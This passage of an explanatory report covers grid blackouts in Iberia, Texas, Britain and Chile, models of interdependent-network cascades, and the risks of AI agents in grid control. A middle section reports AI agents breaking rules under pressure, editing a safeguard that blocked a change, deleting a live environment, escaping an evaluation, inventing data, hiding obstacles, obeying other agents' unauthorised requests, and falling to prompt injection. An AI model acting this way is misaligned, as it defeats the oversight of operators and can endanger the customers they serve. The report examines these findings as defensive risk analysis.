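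Albustami and Taha cite the final report's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, so operators could not have switched in the remaining shunt reactors in time. Only automatic equipment could have helped by then, such as generators that adjust reactive power when the voltage changes. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

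*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain would have lost synchronism even with significantly more inertia. It also rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the blackout. Wind and solar plants could have helped control the voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that disconnecting customers can sometimes make overvoltage worse. Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop solar panels on the same local lines, so the grid loses generation along with demand.

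EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and warns that so many can impair operators' awareness of the grid. Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review and supplied some of its data. They have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator, since the ENTSO-E panel also found that several large conventional power stations had not provided the reactive power expected of them. ENTSO-E represents grid operators, though operators from unaffected countries led its panel. EPRI and the panel agree that voltage control was too weak and too slow.

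The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last group of disconnections tripped, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that several plant owners said they had no fault records, and that local network operators had no actual production data from generators below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar. An agent advising the control room would have lacked the same data.

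Better reasoning alone might not have helped such an agent either. Ordinary contingency analysis covers only the grid's settled state, so it does not check the voltage at each plant's relays in the seconds after a disconnection. Albustami and Taha built a method that checks these voltages and tested it in simulations of four standard networks and a 2,000-bus model that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the time the relays take to act. However, the method needs relay settings or safe bounds on them, which Spanish operators often lacked.

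Overvoltage is a problem outside Spain too. ENTSO-E has attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to it, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity from outside to start. A few, known as black-start units, can start by themselves, typically with a battery or a diesel generator. Operators use them to energise small islands of lines and customers, then enlarge the islands while keeping supply and demand balanced in each. Eventually they connect the islands to each other and to any neighbouring grid that still has power.

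Spain restored its grid using black starts and power from France and Morocco. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight black-start islands running by 15:30. But black starts failed in Galicia, Andalucía and several other areas, which operators had to re-energise from neighbouring zones. Portugal began with two black-start power stations and was connected to Spain at 18:36. Its transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day, and Spain's at about 04:00.

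Some black-start units failed to start. Solar plants that operators could not control made the small islands unstable, because a modest change in output is large compared with an island's total generation. Voice communications also failed at local network companies and power stations, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working.

A country can go decades without a full restart, so weaknesses in its restart plan may stay hidden. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that Spain's restoration process has never had a full test. The regulator wants Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, to exercise more control over the power stations responsible for the restart. ENTSO-E's panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years.

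### Gas, water and telecoms

In Texas in February 2021, shortages of gas and electricity made each other worse. A winter storm froze gas wells and power stations while demand for heating rose sharply. Texas generates much of its electricity from gas, and its gas industry needs electricity for pumps, processing plants and some pipeline compressors. As power stations failed, ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers to keep the grid in balance. Some of those customers were gas facilities missing from the utilities' lists of critical sites. Cutting their power reduced the gas supply, which left some power stations short of fuel.

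The cold started the crisis, and this loop made it worse. A joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, found that frozen equipment caused more power-station failures than fuel problems did. At the worst point, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more power stations could have disconnected automatically, and the whole Texas grid might have collapsed.

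The lists were misconfigured because they left out gas facilities. An agent might find such gaps by comparing the lists with gas companies' electricity accounts. But an agent that used the same incomplete lists to recommend which customers to disconnect would repeat the error in every recommendation.

Water systems need electricity to treat and pump water. In Texas, power cuts, frozen equipment and burst pipes all reduced water pressure, and authorities told millions of people to boil their tap water. Storage tanks can maintain supplies for a while, so a short power cut may not affect customers. Many power stations, in turn, need water for cooling.

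Telecoms have a similar buffer. Many mobile masts and exchanges have batteries, and some have generators, but a blackout can outlast both. The Iberian blackout disrupted telecommunications across much of the peninsula, along with trains and traffic signals. The loss of voice communications slowed the restart, because staff at power stations and local networks have to coordinate each step with the transmission operator. ENTSO-E's panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup for voice and telemetry (remote measurements), independent of public networks.

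### Does connecting networks make them more fragile?

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) argued in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* that the failure of a very small part of one network can fragment a whole system of interdependent networks. In a basic model of this kind of cascade, each node in a power network depends on one node in a communication network, and vice versa. Some power nodes fail at random, and the communication nodes that depend on them fail too. This cuts other communication nodes off from the main part of their network, so they stop working, and the power nodes that depend on them fail in turn. The process repeats until nothing more fails.

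For simple random networks, the outcome follows from a short equation. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node within each network, and S the fraction still working at the end:

- one network alone: S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))
- two networks that depend on each other: S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

The bracket is the chance that a node still has a connection to the main part of its network. The second equation squares it because a node needs a working connection in both networks. With k = 4, a single network shrinks gradually and keeps a connected core until 75% of its nodes have failed. The coupled pair loses its core after only about 39% have failed, when the working fraction drops suddenly from about 31% to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a later review, treats this abrupt collapse as the main difference between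 coupled and isolated networks.

Unlike in this model, a real substation that loses its communication link usually keeps carrying power, although operators can no longer see or control it. Korkali and colleagues also note that substations almost always have backup batteries for their communication equipment. The model is a much better fit for a gas compressor with an electric motor and no backup power.

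Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found a more mixed result with a model that represents load as grains of sand. When a node holds more grains than its limit, it sheds them to its neighbours, which may then overflow too. Some links to a second network helped, because that network could absorb excess load. In one simulation, raising the share of nodes with such a link from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a large cascade in a network by 70%. Beyond an optimum, more links raised the risk again, because they let in load from the second network and increased the total load available to feed a cascade.

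The number of links that was best for one network was not the best for the whole system. Networks that connected to reduce their own large cascades could make larger cascades possible across both. Sand does not follow the laws of electric circuits, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to any actual grid. The conflict between local and overall safety is still plausible in real grids, since neighbours can share reserves but also pass on disturbances.

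Korkali and colleagues modelled power flows more realistically, using a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. Communication links let a control centre see overloads and reduce generation or demand to relieve them. The researchers then made random nodes fail and calculated how often the grid could still serve at least half of its original demand. They tried different assumptions about how a loss of communication and a loss of power affect each other:

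| Assumption | Effect of more links between power and communications |
|---|---|
| Generators and customers disconnect as soon as their communication node fails | More fragile |
| Communication nodes keep working whatever happens to the grid | More robust |
| The chance that a communication node fails equals the share of local demand lost | More robust, but less so than with perfect backup |

Korkali and colleagues' model is better evidence about power grids than the models of Buldyrev and Brummitt, because it includes how power reroutes and the benefit of being able to intervene. It still assumes that the control centre chooses good actions. Korkali and colleagues did not model a faulty agent, which could use the same links to send harmful commands to many places. Their result supports connecting grids to reliable control systems with good backup, but it is much weaker evidence about connecting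 them to unreliable ones.

Researchers also disagree about Italy's nationwide blackout of 2003, which is often cited in this debate. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a companion to the paper by Buldyrev and colleagues, presents it as a result of the coupling between power and communications. Korkali and colleagues say that communication failures prolonged the blackout by hampering restoration, which they distinguish from spreading it to more of the country. The Iberian evidence from 2025 fits this distinction, because the voltage cascade ended before anyone could have made a call, but failed phones slowed the restart.

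### What happens to an agent when the power fails?

An agent can stop working during a blackout even if the computer that runs its AI model still has power. Large data centres usually have backup generators, and the model may run in another country. But the agent also needs the control centre's network, a telecoms connection and fresh measurements from substations. If the utility reaches the model over the public internet, it adds a dependency that grid control has traditionally avoided. None of the main automatic and emergency control schemes that Korkali and colleagues described in 2017 relied on the public internet.

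When an agent only gives advice, losing it should just slow people down, if they can still do the work without it. A dispatcher who normally asks an agent for restoration procedures needs an offline copy of those procedures. Running a smaller model on the utility's own computers would remove the need for the cloud, but the model would still need power and data. The 24 hours of backup that ENTSO-E's panel recommended would help only if it also covered the connections and computers that the agent uses.

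Anyone using an AI agent in a closed loop must decide what equipment does when commands stop arriving. It might hold its last setpoint, return to a safe default or switch to local automatic control. Holding the last setpoint can work for a brief interruption but may be dangerous when the grid is changing quickly. Spain's HVDC link to France, which no AI agent controlled, illustrates the problem. Operators had set it to carry constant power, and it kept exporting to France until 12:33:24, by which time the Iberian grid was already short of generation.

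A connection could also fail halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has to close one line before opening another, and it loses contact after sending the first command. It may have no confirmation that the breaker closed. Resending the command when contact returns may be harmless, but opening the second line without checking that the first is closed could cut off customers. Local equipment should therefore be able to reject expired commands, and the agent should have to recheck the breaker positions before it continues.

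During restoration, even an agent that works correctly may have an outdated picture of the grid. Staff may have operated breakers by hand, and some substations may not be reporting. State estimation works poorly when many measurements are missing, and the network model may still show lines without power as in service. Reconnecting 50 MW of customers could be harmless on the normal grid but collapse a small black-start island.

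## Why would an AI agent take a control action nobody authorised?

An AI agent can take an unauthorised control action to finish its task. When something blocks the direct way to do it, the agent may find another way that its tools allow but nobody approved. Bad information can also lead to this, for example if the agent invents a fact or follows an instruction that someone hid in a document. Most of the evidence comes from coding and office software, where companies already let agents change live systems.

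### Four cases on one grid

Suppose a utility uses an agent to prepare maintenance on a transmission line. The agent reads the outage schedule and runs studies, and a dispatcher does the switching.

An agent without permission to operate equipment can still open a line's breaker if it finds a SCADA password in an old maintenance script and logs in with it.

An agent may also have the technical access to send a command but no approval to send it. This could happen if IT staff set up the agent by copying a dispatcher's account, while company procedure still required a dispatcher to release every switching command. SCADA would accept the agent's command because the account has the right to send it.

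A misread approval is harder to spot afterwards. For example, a dispatcher might write "fine for Thursday" under an outage plan, meaning that the work can go ahead once the power flow on the parallel lines is low enough. The agent takes the note as permission to switch and opens the breaker on Thursday morning, while the flow is still high.

Finally, the agent may have permission to act but fail to foresee the physical effect. Suppose it is allowed to lower a solar plant's output by up to 50 MW and lowers it by 40 MW. The plant then absorbs less reactive power, the local voltage rises and a relay disconnects a neighbouring plant, as happened in Spain in April 2025. The utility technically authorised this command, though nobody would have authorised the result. Tighter permissions would not have helped here, though they could have prevented the misuse of the password or the copied account.

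### Pressure to finish the task

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measures how often LLMs break an explicit rule when obeying it keeps them from finishing a task. Each model gets a task and two tools that can supposedly complete it. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, which is attributed to the system behind the tool and not to the model's request. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

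If the model doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior staff. Depending on the test, the messages are about pressures such as a deadline, the company's finances or plans to replace the model. The model has up to 12 turns after each message. The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure, and Sehwag and colleagues ran it on 12 models from 2025 or earlier.

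The models used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with pressure. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.1% to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Failure to recognise the rule does not explain this, because when asked, the models correctly identified the tool as forbidden more than 99% of the time.

These averages probably overstate the effect of the messages. A model that receives every message has up to 156 turns to break the rule, compared with 12 in the test without pressure, and it sees the permitted tool fail many more times. A fairer comparison would let the models fail for as long without any messages. Still, the messages seem to matter, because in some models more than 90% of the violations came immediately after a message.

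Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name also raised the average rate under pressure from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the warning about its consequences stayed the same. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. This is worrying for grid software, where a dangerous function can have a name as ordinary as "update line rating".

The scenarios concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves, so the percentages don't predict how an agent would behave in a control room. But an agent there could easily face similar conditions during a bad storm, with failing tools, a short deadline and urgent messages from managers all at once.

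### Results on 2026 models

Newer models break rules less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model, which OpenAI released in September, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past a second AI model that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around an access error or policy warning | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
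| Same tasks, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mostly tried to get past the second model by retrying a similar command, against its instructions. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in OpenAI's setup of the check. OpenAI built this test and the one with access errors after training Astra, so Astra could not have trained on them. The test with access errors mostly involved low stakes and left out safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the workarounds.

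The workplace tasks involve software such as email, browsers and sales systems, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Unlike PropensityBench's tasks, they can always be completed safely. Telling the models when to ask the user cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's. A plausible reason is that Astra already asks when it recognises that an action needs approval, and most of its remaining failures occur when it doesn't recognise this. If so, an instruction to "ask before any important action" would prevent few of them.

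For the last row, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the final step in a simulation. An AI monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as serious, meaning a reasonable user would strongly object. In one, a user asked for an emergency change to a live system. A safeguard blocked the change because it came from an unreviewed version of the code, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again. On a grid, the equivalent would be changing an interlock, which blocks unsafe switching, because it prevented an urgent repair.

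Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

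Progress has also been uneven. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's release partly because it could carry on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. The model had also become better at completing tasks rather than stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Utilities would face the same difficulty, because they would want an agent to keep looking for a workable outage date after the first one failed, but to stop trying to open a breaker after SCADA rejected the command.

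In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An agent with this fault could run a contingency study without one of its input files and give the dispatcher a report that looked complete. The agent would have done nothing unauthorised, but the dispatcher might rely on the report to approve an action that the study never covered.

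### Vague goals

OpenAI attributes misbehaviour by coding agents mostly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, as if anything not clearly forbidden were allowed. Suppose a dispatcher tells an agent to "keep the transformer below its limit this afternoon". The agent could do that by disconnecting a few thousand customers. A human colleague would know that this was a last resort, but the agent might treat it as allowed because the dispatcher didn't rule it out.

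Explicitly telling an AI agent what is off limits can make it much less likely to take unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so it might have behaved differently on a real network.

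Explicit limits seem to work well, but only against actions that someone has thought to forbid. A utility can forbid an agent from disconnecting customers or changing line limits, but it can't list every harmful combination of permitted actions on a grid whose condition changes all day.

The institute also saw something close to a misread approval. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes it went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated. Outage-management software could easily create the same situation by replying "request received" before a dispatcher has read the request.

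### Credentials that allow too much

An agent with its user's full rights can do anything the user can, including things the task doesn't require. In the best-known case, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

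Amazon disputes this account and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It also says the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places that region in mainland China. Employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

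Amazon and the newspaper agree that someone had more access than they should have had, but disagree about whether the agent's choice was also a cause. Amazon's statement doesn't mention Kiro or the deletion, so it doesn't answer the most important part of the newspaper's account. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live system to fix it. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution whichever account is right.

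An agent can also give a program more permissions than it needs. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing software tests and merge the repairs. Astra enabled every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. Similarly, a dispatcher who asked for a nightly check of line loadings could end up with a program that could also change them.

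In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, Digital Trends reports.

### Instructions hidden in tickets and documents

An LLM receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document, which is known as prompt injection. CISA and ASD's ACSC list it among the risks of using AI with operational technology (OT). An agent that reviews outage requests is exposed to such attacks because it has to read notes and attachments from many other companies.

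Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 such attacks on OpenAI's models in coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% is still far too high for an agent that can operate breakers.

The same weakness could lead to an unauthorised action without an attacker. A maintenance ticket might tell a field crew to open a breaker before starting work. If an agent with switching rights read the ticket while preparing a summary, it might open the breaker itself.

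### Invented facts

An AI agent can take an unauthorised action because it has made up information that makes the action look permissible. If a substation stops reporting the flow on a line, an agent might fill the gap with a plausible 350 MW when the real figure is 440 MW. It would then see room to send more power through a line that is already overloaded. An agent could also invent a dispatcher's approval, which would then appear in its records as real. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT, partly because they can make things up in this way.

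OpenAI tested models for a related fault. It gave them tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the company's own development work. In one, a model used a leaked access key without permission, then invented the figures it couldn't find, according to Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself about concealing mistakes and making up missing data. Such notes are a particular problem for an agent that works over several shifts, because a later session may treat an invented number as a measurement.

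### Errors that pass from one agent to another

Ghosh and Mittal warn that misinformation can build up when LLM agents in power engineering rewrite each other's text. Suppose an outage request says that a line can return to service at 14:00 if a relay test succeeds. One agent summarises this as "line expected back at 14:00", and a scheduling agent records the line as available from then. Without any agent exceeding its permissions, a third agent then adjusts generation as if the line were in service, although every study except its own still shows the line as disconnected.

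A condition in the original request is more likely to be lost the more agents it passes through. If each agent kept the condition 98% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five would lose it almost 10% of the time. Giving each agent the original request as well as the previous agent's summary would help, although agents built on the same model could still make the same mistake.

Agents can pass on requests as well as facts. Business Today describes another of OpenAI's six cases, in which AI systems that couldn't find some files began leaving requests for each other in an internal code repository. On a grid, a switching agent might treat a request from a planning agent as if a dispatcher had approved it. When OpenAI tested models with unauthorised instructions on a simulated message board for agents, GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

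### How far does this evidence apply to OT?

Coding agents can usually write and run their own programs, so they have many ways around an obstacle. A grid agent might only have tools to read measurements, run a study and propose a setpoint, so it couldn't edit a safeguard or search a server for passwords. Failures that depend on improvisation should therefore be rarer in OT, as long as utilities keep access that narrow. The AWS case shows that one wrongly configured role can remove that limit.

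Pressure and vague goals are likely to carry over better, because they affect how the model chooses among whatever tools it has. Even an agent that can only propose setpoints could choose badly, for example by basing a proposal on an invented measurement.

Mistakes in OT may also be much harder to reverse. Software teams can often restore a deleted environment from a copy, and AWS's system came back after 13 hours. A dispatcher can reclose a breaker within seconds, but that won't undo a cascade that has already started. Even retrying a command, the mildest failure in OpenAI's tests, could be dangerous. If an agent sends "lower output by 40 MW", gets no confirmation and sends it again, the power station may cut its output by 80 MW. Commanding a final output level instead of a change would avoid this problem.

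Even a low error rate can produce regular errors at the scale of a large grid. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's rate of serious flags was roughly one in 1,600. At that rate, an agent that decided all of CAISO's 700 or so new outage requests a day by itself would make about three serious errors a week. The rate for outage requests could be different, but a utility would need it to be much lower than one in 1,600, or need a reliable check on each command, before it let an agent act alone on that many requests.

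None of these experiments tests whether an agent can foresee a physical effect. PropensityBench tells the model what harm the forbidden tool would do, and the workplace tests mostly involve actions whose consequences a careful office worker could recognise. The effect of lowering a solar plant's output by 40 MW depends on the voltage, the relay settings and which other plants are connected. An agent that follows every rule and asks permission whenever it is unsure could still send that command, because it would have permission and no reason to be unsure.

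## How can AI errors in equipment settings and maintenance cause failures?

An AI agent can help cause an outage without operating a breaker, by entering a wrong relay setting that goes unnoticed until the next disturbance. Maintenance errors can also take time to cause a failure, for example when a model doesn't detect that a transformer is about to fail. Relay settings or unplanned work on protection equipment contributed to large outages in Great Britain in 2019 and Chile in 2025. Neither outage involved AI, but an agent could make the same mistakes.

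### Settings that can cause an outage

| Setting | What it controls | What a wrong value can do |
|---|---|---|
| Relay threshold | The voltage, current or frequency at which a relay disconnects equipment | Disconnect healthy equipment, or leave a fault connected |
| Inverter mode | How a solar plant, wind farm or battery adjusts its reactive power | Push the local voltage further out of range |
| Line rating | The limit that control-room software uses for a line | Hide an overload from contingency analysis, or waste capacity |
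| Transformer tap | The ratio between a transformer's input and output voltage | Make the voltage too high or too low for everything the transformer supplies |

An inverter is the electronic device that connects solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Depending on its operating mode, the same plant can steady the voltage or disturb it, as the Spanish plants with a fixed power factor did in April 2025.

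A correct setting can also become wrong when conditions change. A line can safely carry more power in winter because cold air cools it. If the winter rating stays in the EMS into summer, flows that overheat the line may pass contingency analysis.

### Why a wrong setting can stay hidden

A wrong relay threshold may go unnoticed for years because the relay does nothing until its measurements reach the threshold, whereas a wrong tap position usually shows up in voltage readings within minutes. Suppose a generator's relay should act below 47.5 Hz but someone enters 49 Hz. As long as the frequency stays above 49 Hz, the relay does nothing, just as it would with the correct setting.

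If the frequency falls to 49 Hz at random times, once every five years on average, the chance of a year without such a fall is e^(−1/5), or about 82%. The chance of five years without one is about 37%. Five trouble-free years are weak evidence that the setting is right, but an agent that learns from operating records might treat them as strong evidence.

Engineers can test a relay by feeding it artificial measurements to see whether it acts at the value in its settings file. If that value is wrong, the relay will still pass the test.

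### How an agent could create, copy or rely on an error

A current transformer scales down the current in a line before a relay measures it. If the ratio is 200 to 1, a relay that should act at 1,200 amperes needs a setting of 6. Suppose an agent calculates the setting from an old record that gives the ratio as 160 to 1. It enters 7.5, and the relay will not act until the current reaches 1,500 amperes. The agent's arithmetic is correct and 7.5 looks like a normal setting, so a reviewer who didn't check the ratio would probably approve it.

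An engineer who made this mistake by hand would probably affect one substation, but an agent could reuse the calculation as a template and copy the error to hundreds of relays in a night. That is much worse than hundreds of unrelated errors because one disturbance could trigger all of them at once, which N-1 security does not cover.

An agent can also rely on an error that someone else made. If a database wrongly lists a power station as staying connected down to 47.5 Hz, an agent planning for a large loss of generation will count on the station's output and may recommend too little reserve.

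### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52:33, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The fault lasted less than a tenth of a second and should have been routine. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the British energy regulator's account of its investigation, describes the losses that followed:

| What stopped supplying power | Loss (MW) | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators | about 150 | Relays detected a sudden shift in the voltage waveform |
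| Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 | Its voltage control became unstable |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 | Its speed sensors disagreed |
| More small generators | 350–430 | Relays detected frequency falling faster than 0.125 Hz per second |
| Gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | Steam pressure was too high |
| Probably more small generators | about 200 | Some relays acted at 49 Hz |

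The relays are meant to disconnect small generators when their local network loses its connection to the main grid, so that they don't keep feeding it. In this case the connection was intact, and Ofgem says the 350–430 MW of generation disconnected unnecessarily because of settings that older rules had allowed.

Hornsea 1 and the steam turbine together lost 981 MW, just under the 1,000 MW loss that the system operator, ESO, held reserves for. The loss of the first group of small generators raised the total to 1,131 MW. ESO regarded that group's loss as expected after a lightning strike, but its reserves covered only the loss of the largest single source of power.

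The first group also made the second more likely to disconnect. By the formula for the initial rate at which frequency falls, the grid needed about 196 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy to keep that rate below 0.125 Hz per second after losing 981 MW, and about 226 gigawatt-seconds after losing 1,131 MW.

Reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz. About a minute after the lightning strike, the gas turbine shut down and the frequency started to fall again. At 48.8 Hz, under-frequency relays began disconnecting customers, eventually cutting off 1.15 million. This removed 892 MW of demand from local networks, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW, apparently because around 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time. Ofgem said the reasons for that loss needed to be better understood.

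Wrong or outdated settings did not start this outage, and Ofgem doesn't say whether customers would have kept their supply if the small generators had stayed connected. In that case, the reserves would have covered the initial loss. Losing the gas turbine as well would have pushed the total above the reserves, though ESO might have found more power in the minute before the turbine was lost.

ESO already knew about the 0.125 Hz setting and accounted for it when managing the grid, and an industry programme to change such settings was under way. The settings at 49 Hz were more of a surprise, and they also affected trains. Protection systems shut down 29 trains when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although the rail standard set the lower operating limit at 47 Hz. The train settings seem to have followed the standard's range for normal operation, which was 49–51 Hz. Drivers could restart some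 trains, but 22 needed a technician, which caused much of the disruption on lines into two London stations.

Hornsea's failure is harder to classify. Its control system did not respond to the fault as expected, and Ofgem recommended more robust compliance tests and better modelling of complex generators. An AI agent whose grid model assumed that Hornsea would respond as expected would have missed the danger.

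Two local network companies also made a mistake by reconnecting customers before ESO had instructed them to, which Ofgem says could have jeopardised the recovery. An AI agent that detected rising frequency and had permission to reconnect customers could easily make the same mistake.

### Chile, 25 February 2025

Chile's blackout began with repair work on a protection system's communication link. The system used line differential relays, which have to exchange measurements to compare the current entering one end of a line with the current leaving the other. A difference suggests that current is escaping through a fault, so the relays disconnect the line.

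At 13:35, the transmission company Interchile reported that the main communication module for one set of relays had failed on both circuits of a 500 kV line. A second set was working through a backup link, so the grid coordinator, the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional (CEN), saw no reason to change how it ran the grid, according to AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025).

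At 15:15, Interchile's staff were on site trying to restore the link. As the first set of relays resynchronised, it disconnected both circuits, although neither had a fault. According to the CEN's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), the line was carrying about 1,800 MW from north to south. That power shifted onto parallel 220 kV lines, which disconnected within about 1.5 seconds.

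This split the grid into two islands. The southern one had too little generation and collapsed in about five seconds. The northern one had too much and lasted about four minutes before high voltage caused a series of disconnections. All 11,066 MW of demand on the national grid lost supply.

The CEN found that Interchile had worked on the protection system without authorisation and without telling the national control centre. The CEN argues that it could have taken precautions, and the event would not have escalated, if Interchile had asked first and declared the risk. One such precaution would be to keep the line flow low enough for the grid to survive losing both circuits, a double loss that normal N-1 security did not cover.

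The CEN had an interest in this explanation because the electricity regulator also accused its board of failing to keep the grid secure. But the regulator agreed that Interchile was at fault. El Mostrador's *SEC entrega primeras multas por el blackout del 25-F* (2026) reports that the regulator fined Interchile about 12.5 billion pesos for causing the blackout and working on its equipment without proper coordination, and gave five CEN board members smaller fines. A court annulled the board members' fines in November 2026 because the regulator had not shown specific negligence linking them to the blackout, according to 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026).

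Interchile called the relays' action unexpected and was still investigating its origin when the CEN published its study in March 2025. Global Transmission reports that the CEN released the final technical audit of the line's protection, control and telecoms systems in November 2025.

Most importantly for AI agents, the task may have looked harmless, because restoring a communication link sounds like office IT work and includes no command to open a breaker. A utility might forbid an agent from switching anything but let it restart network equipment, which could be enough to disconnect a line. Interchile also told the CEN that nobody had maintained these protection and communication systems in the previous 24 months. An agent relying on such a record would not have known that anyone was working on them.

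### How settings made Chile's blackout worse

The southern island might have survived if more equipment had behaved as the CEN expected. The Nueva Renca power station disconnected 165 MW at 48 Hz, although the rules required it to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz. That was a small amount compared with the 1,800 MW the south had lost, but large customers who had agreed to automatic disconnection also provided about 322 MW less relief than they had promised. On some local networks, disconnection removed more generation than demand, which worsened the shortage by 83.5 MW.

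The CEN also commissioned a study from academics led by Claudia Rahmann of the University of Chile. Peña reported its conclusions in the newspaper *Diario Financiero* in August 2025. The study found that both islands could have stayed stable if all generators had remained connected and the emergency controls had worked as instructed. It also criticised a delay of more than five years in building an automatic scheme to split the grid safely. Interchile's work explains how the event started, and other companies' equipment and the missing scheme help explain why it became a total blackout. In October 2026, Cooperativa's *Coordinador eléctrico* (2026) reported that experts had drawn up a plan of 20 measures to contain the effects of disturbances.

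Another wrong setting came to light only during the restart. When operators switch on a large transformer, it briefly draws a surge of current that can look like an internal fault. Relays normally use the waveform to tell the two apart. At the Kimal substation in northern Chile, relays disconnected two transformers five times in under a day because the setting for recognising the surge was wrong for the conditions. It could have worked for years on the normal grid but was not suited to the weak, partly restored one.

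### Could an agent have found these errors first?

An agent with access to the actual relay settings could probably have found Nueva Renca's error, because 48 Hz is plainly above the limit of 47.5 Hz. Software can fairly easily compare thousands of settings with a written rule, which is tedious for people. The agent would also only be advising, so a false alarm would take some of an engineer's time but would not change any equipment.

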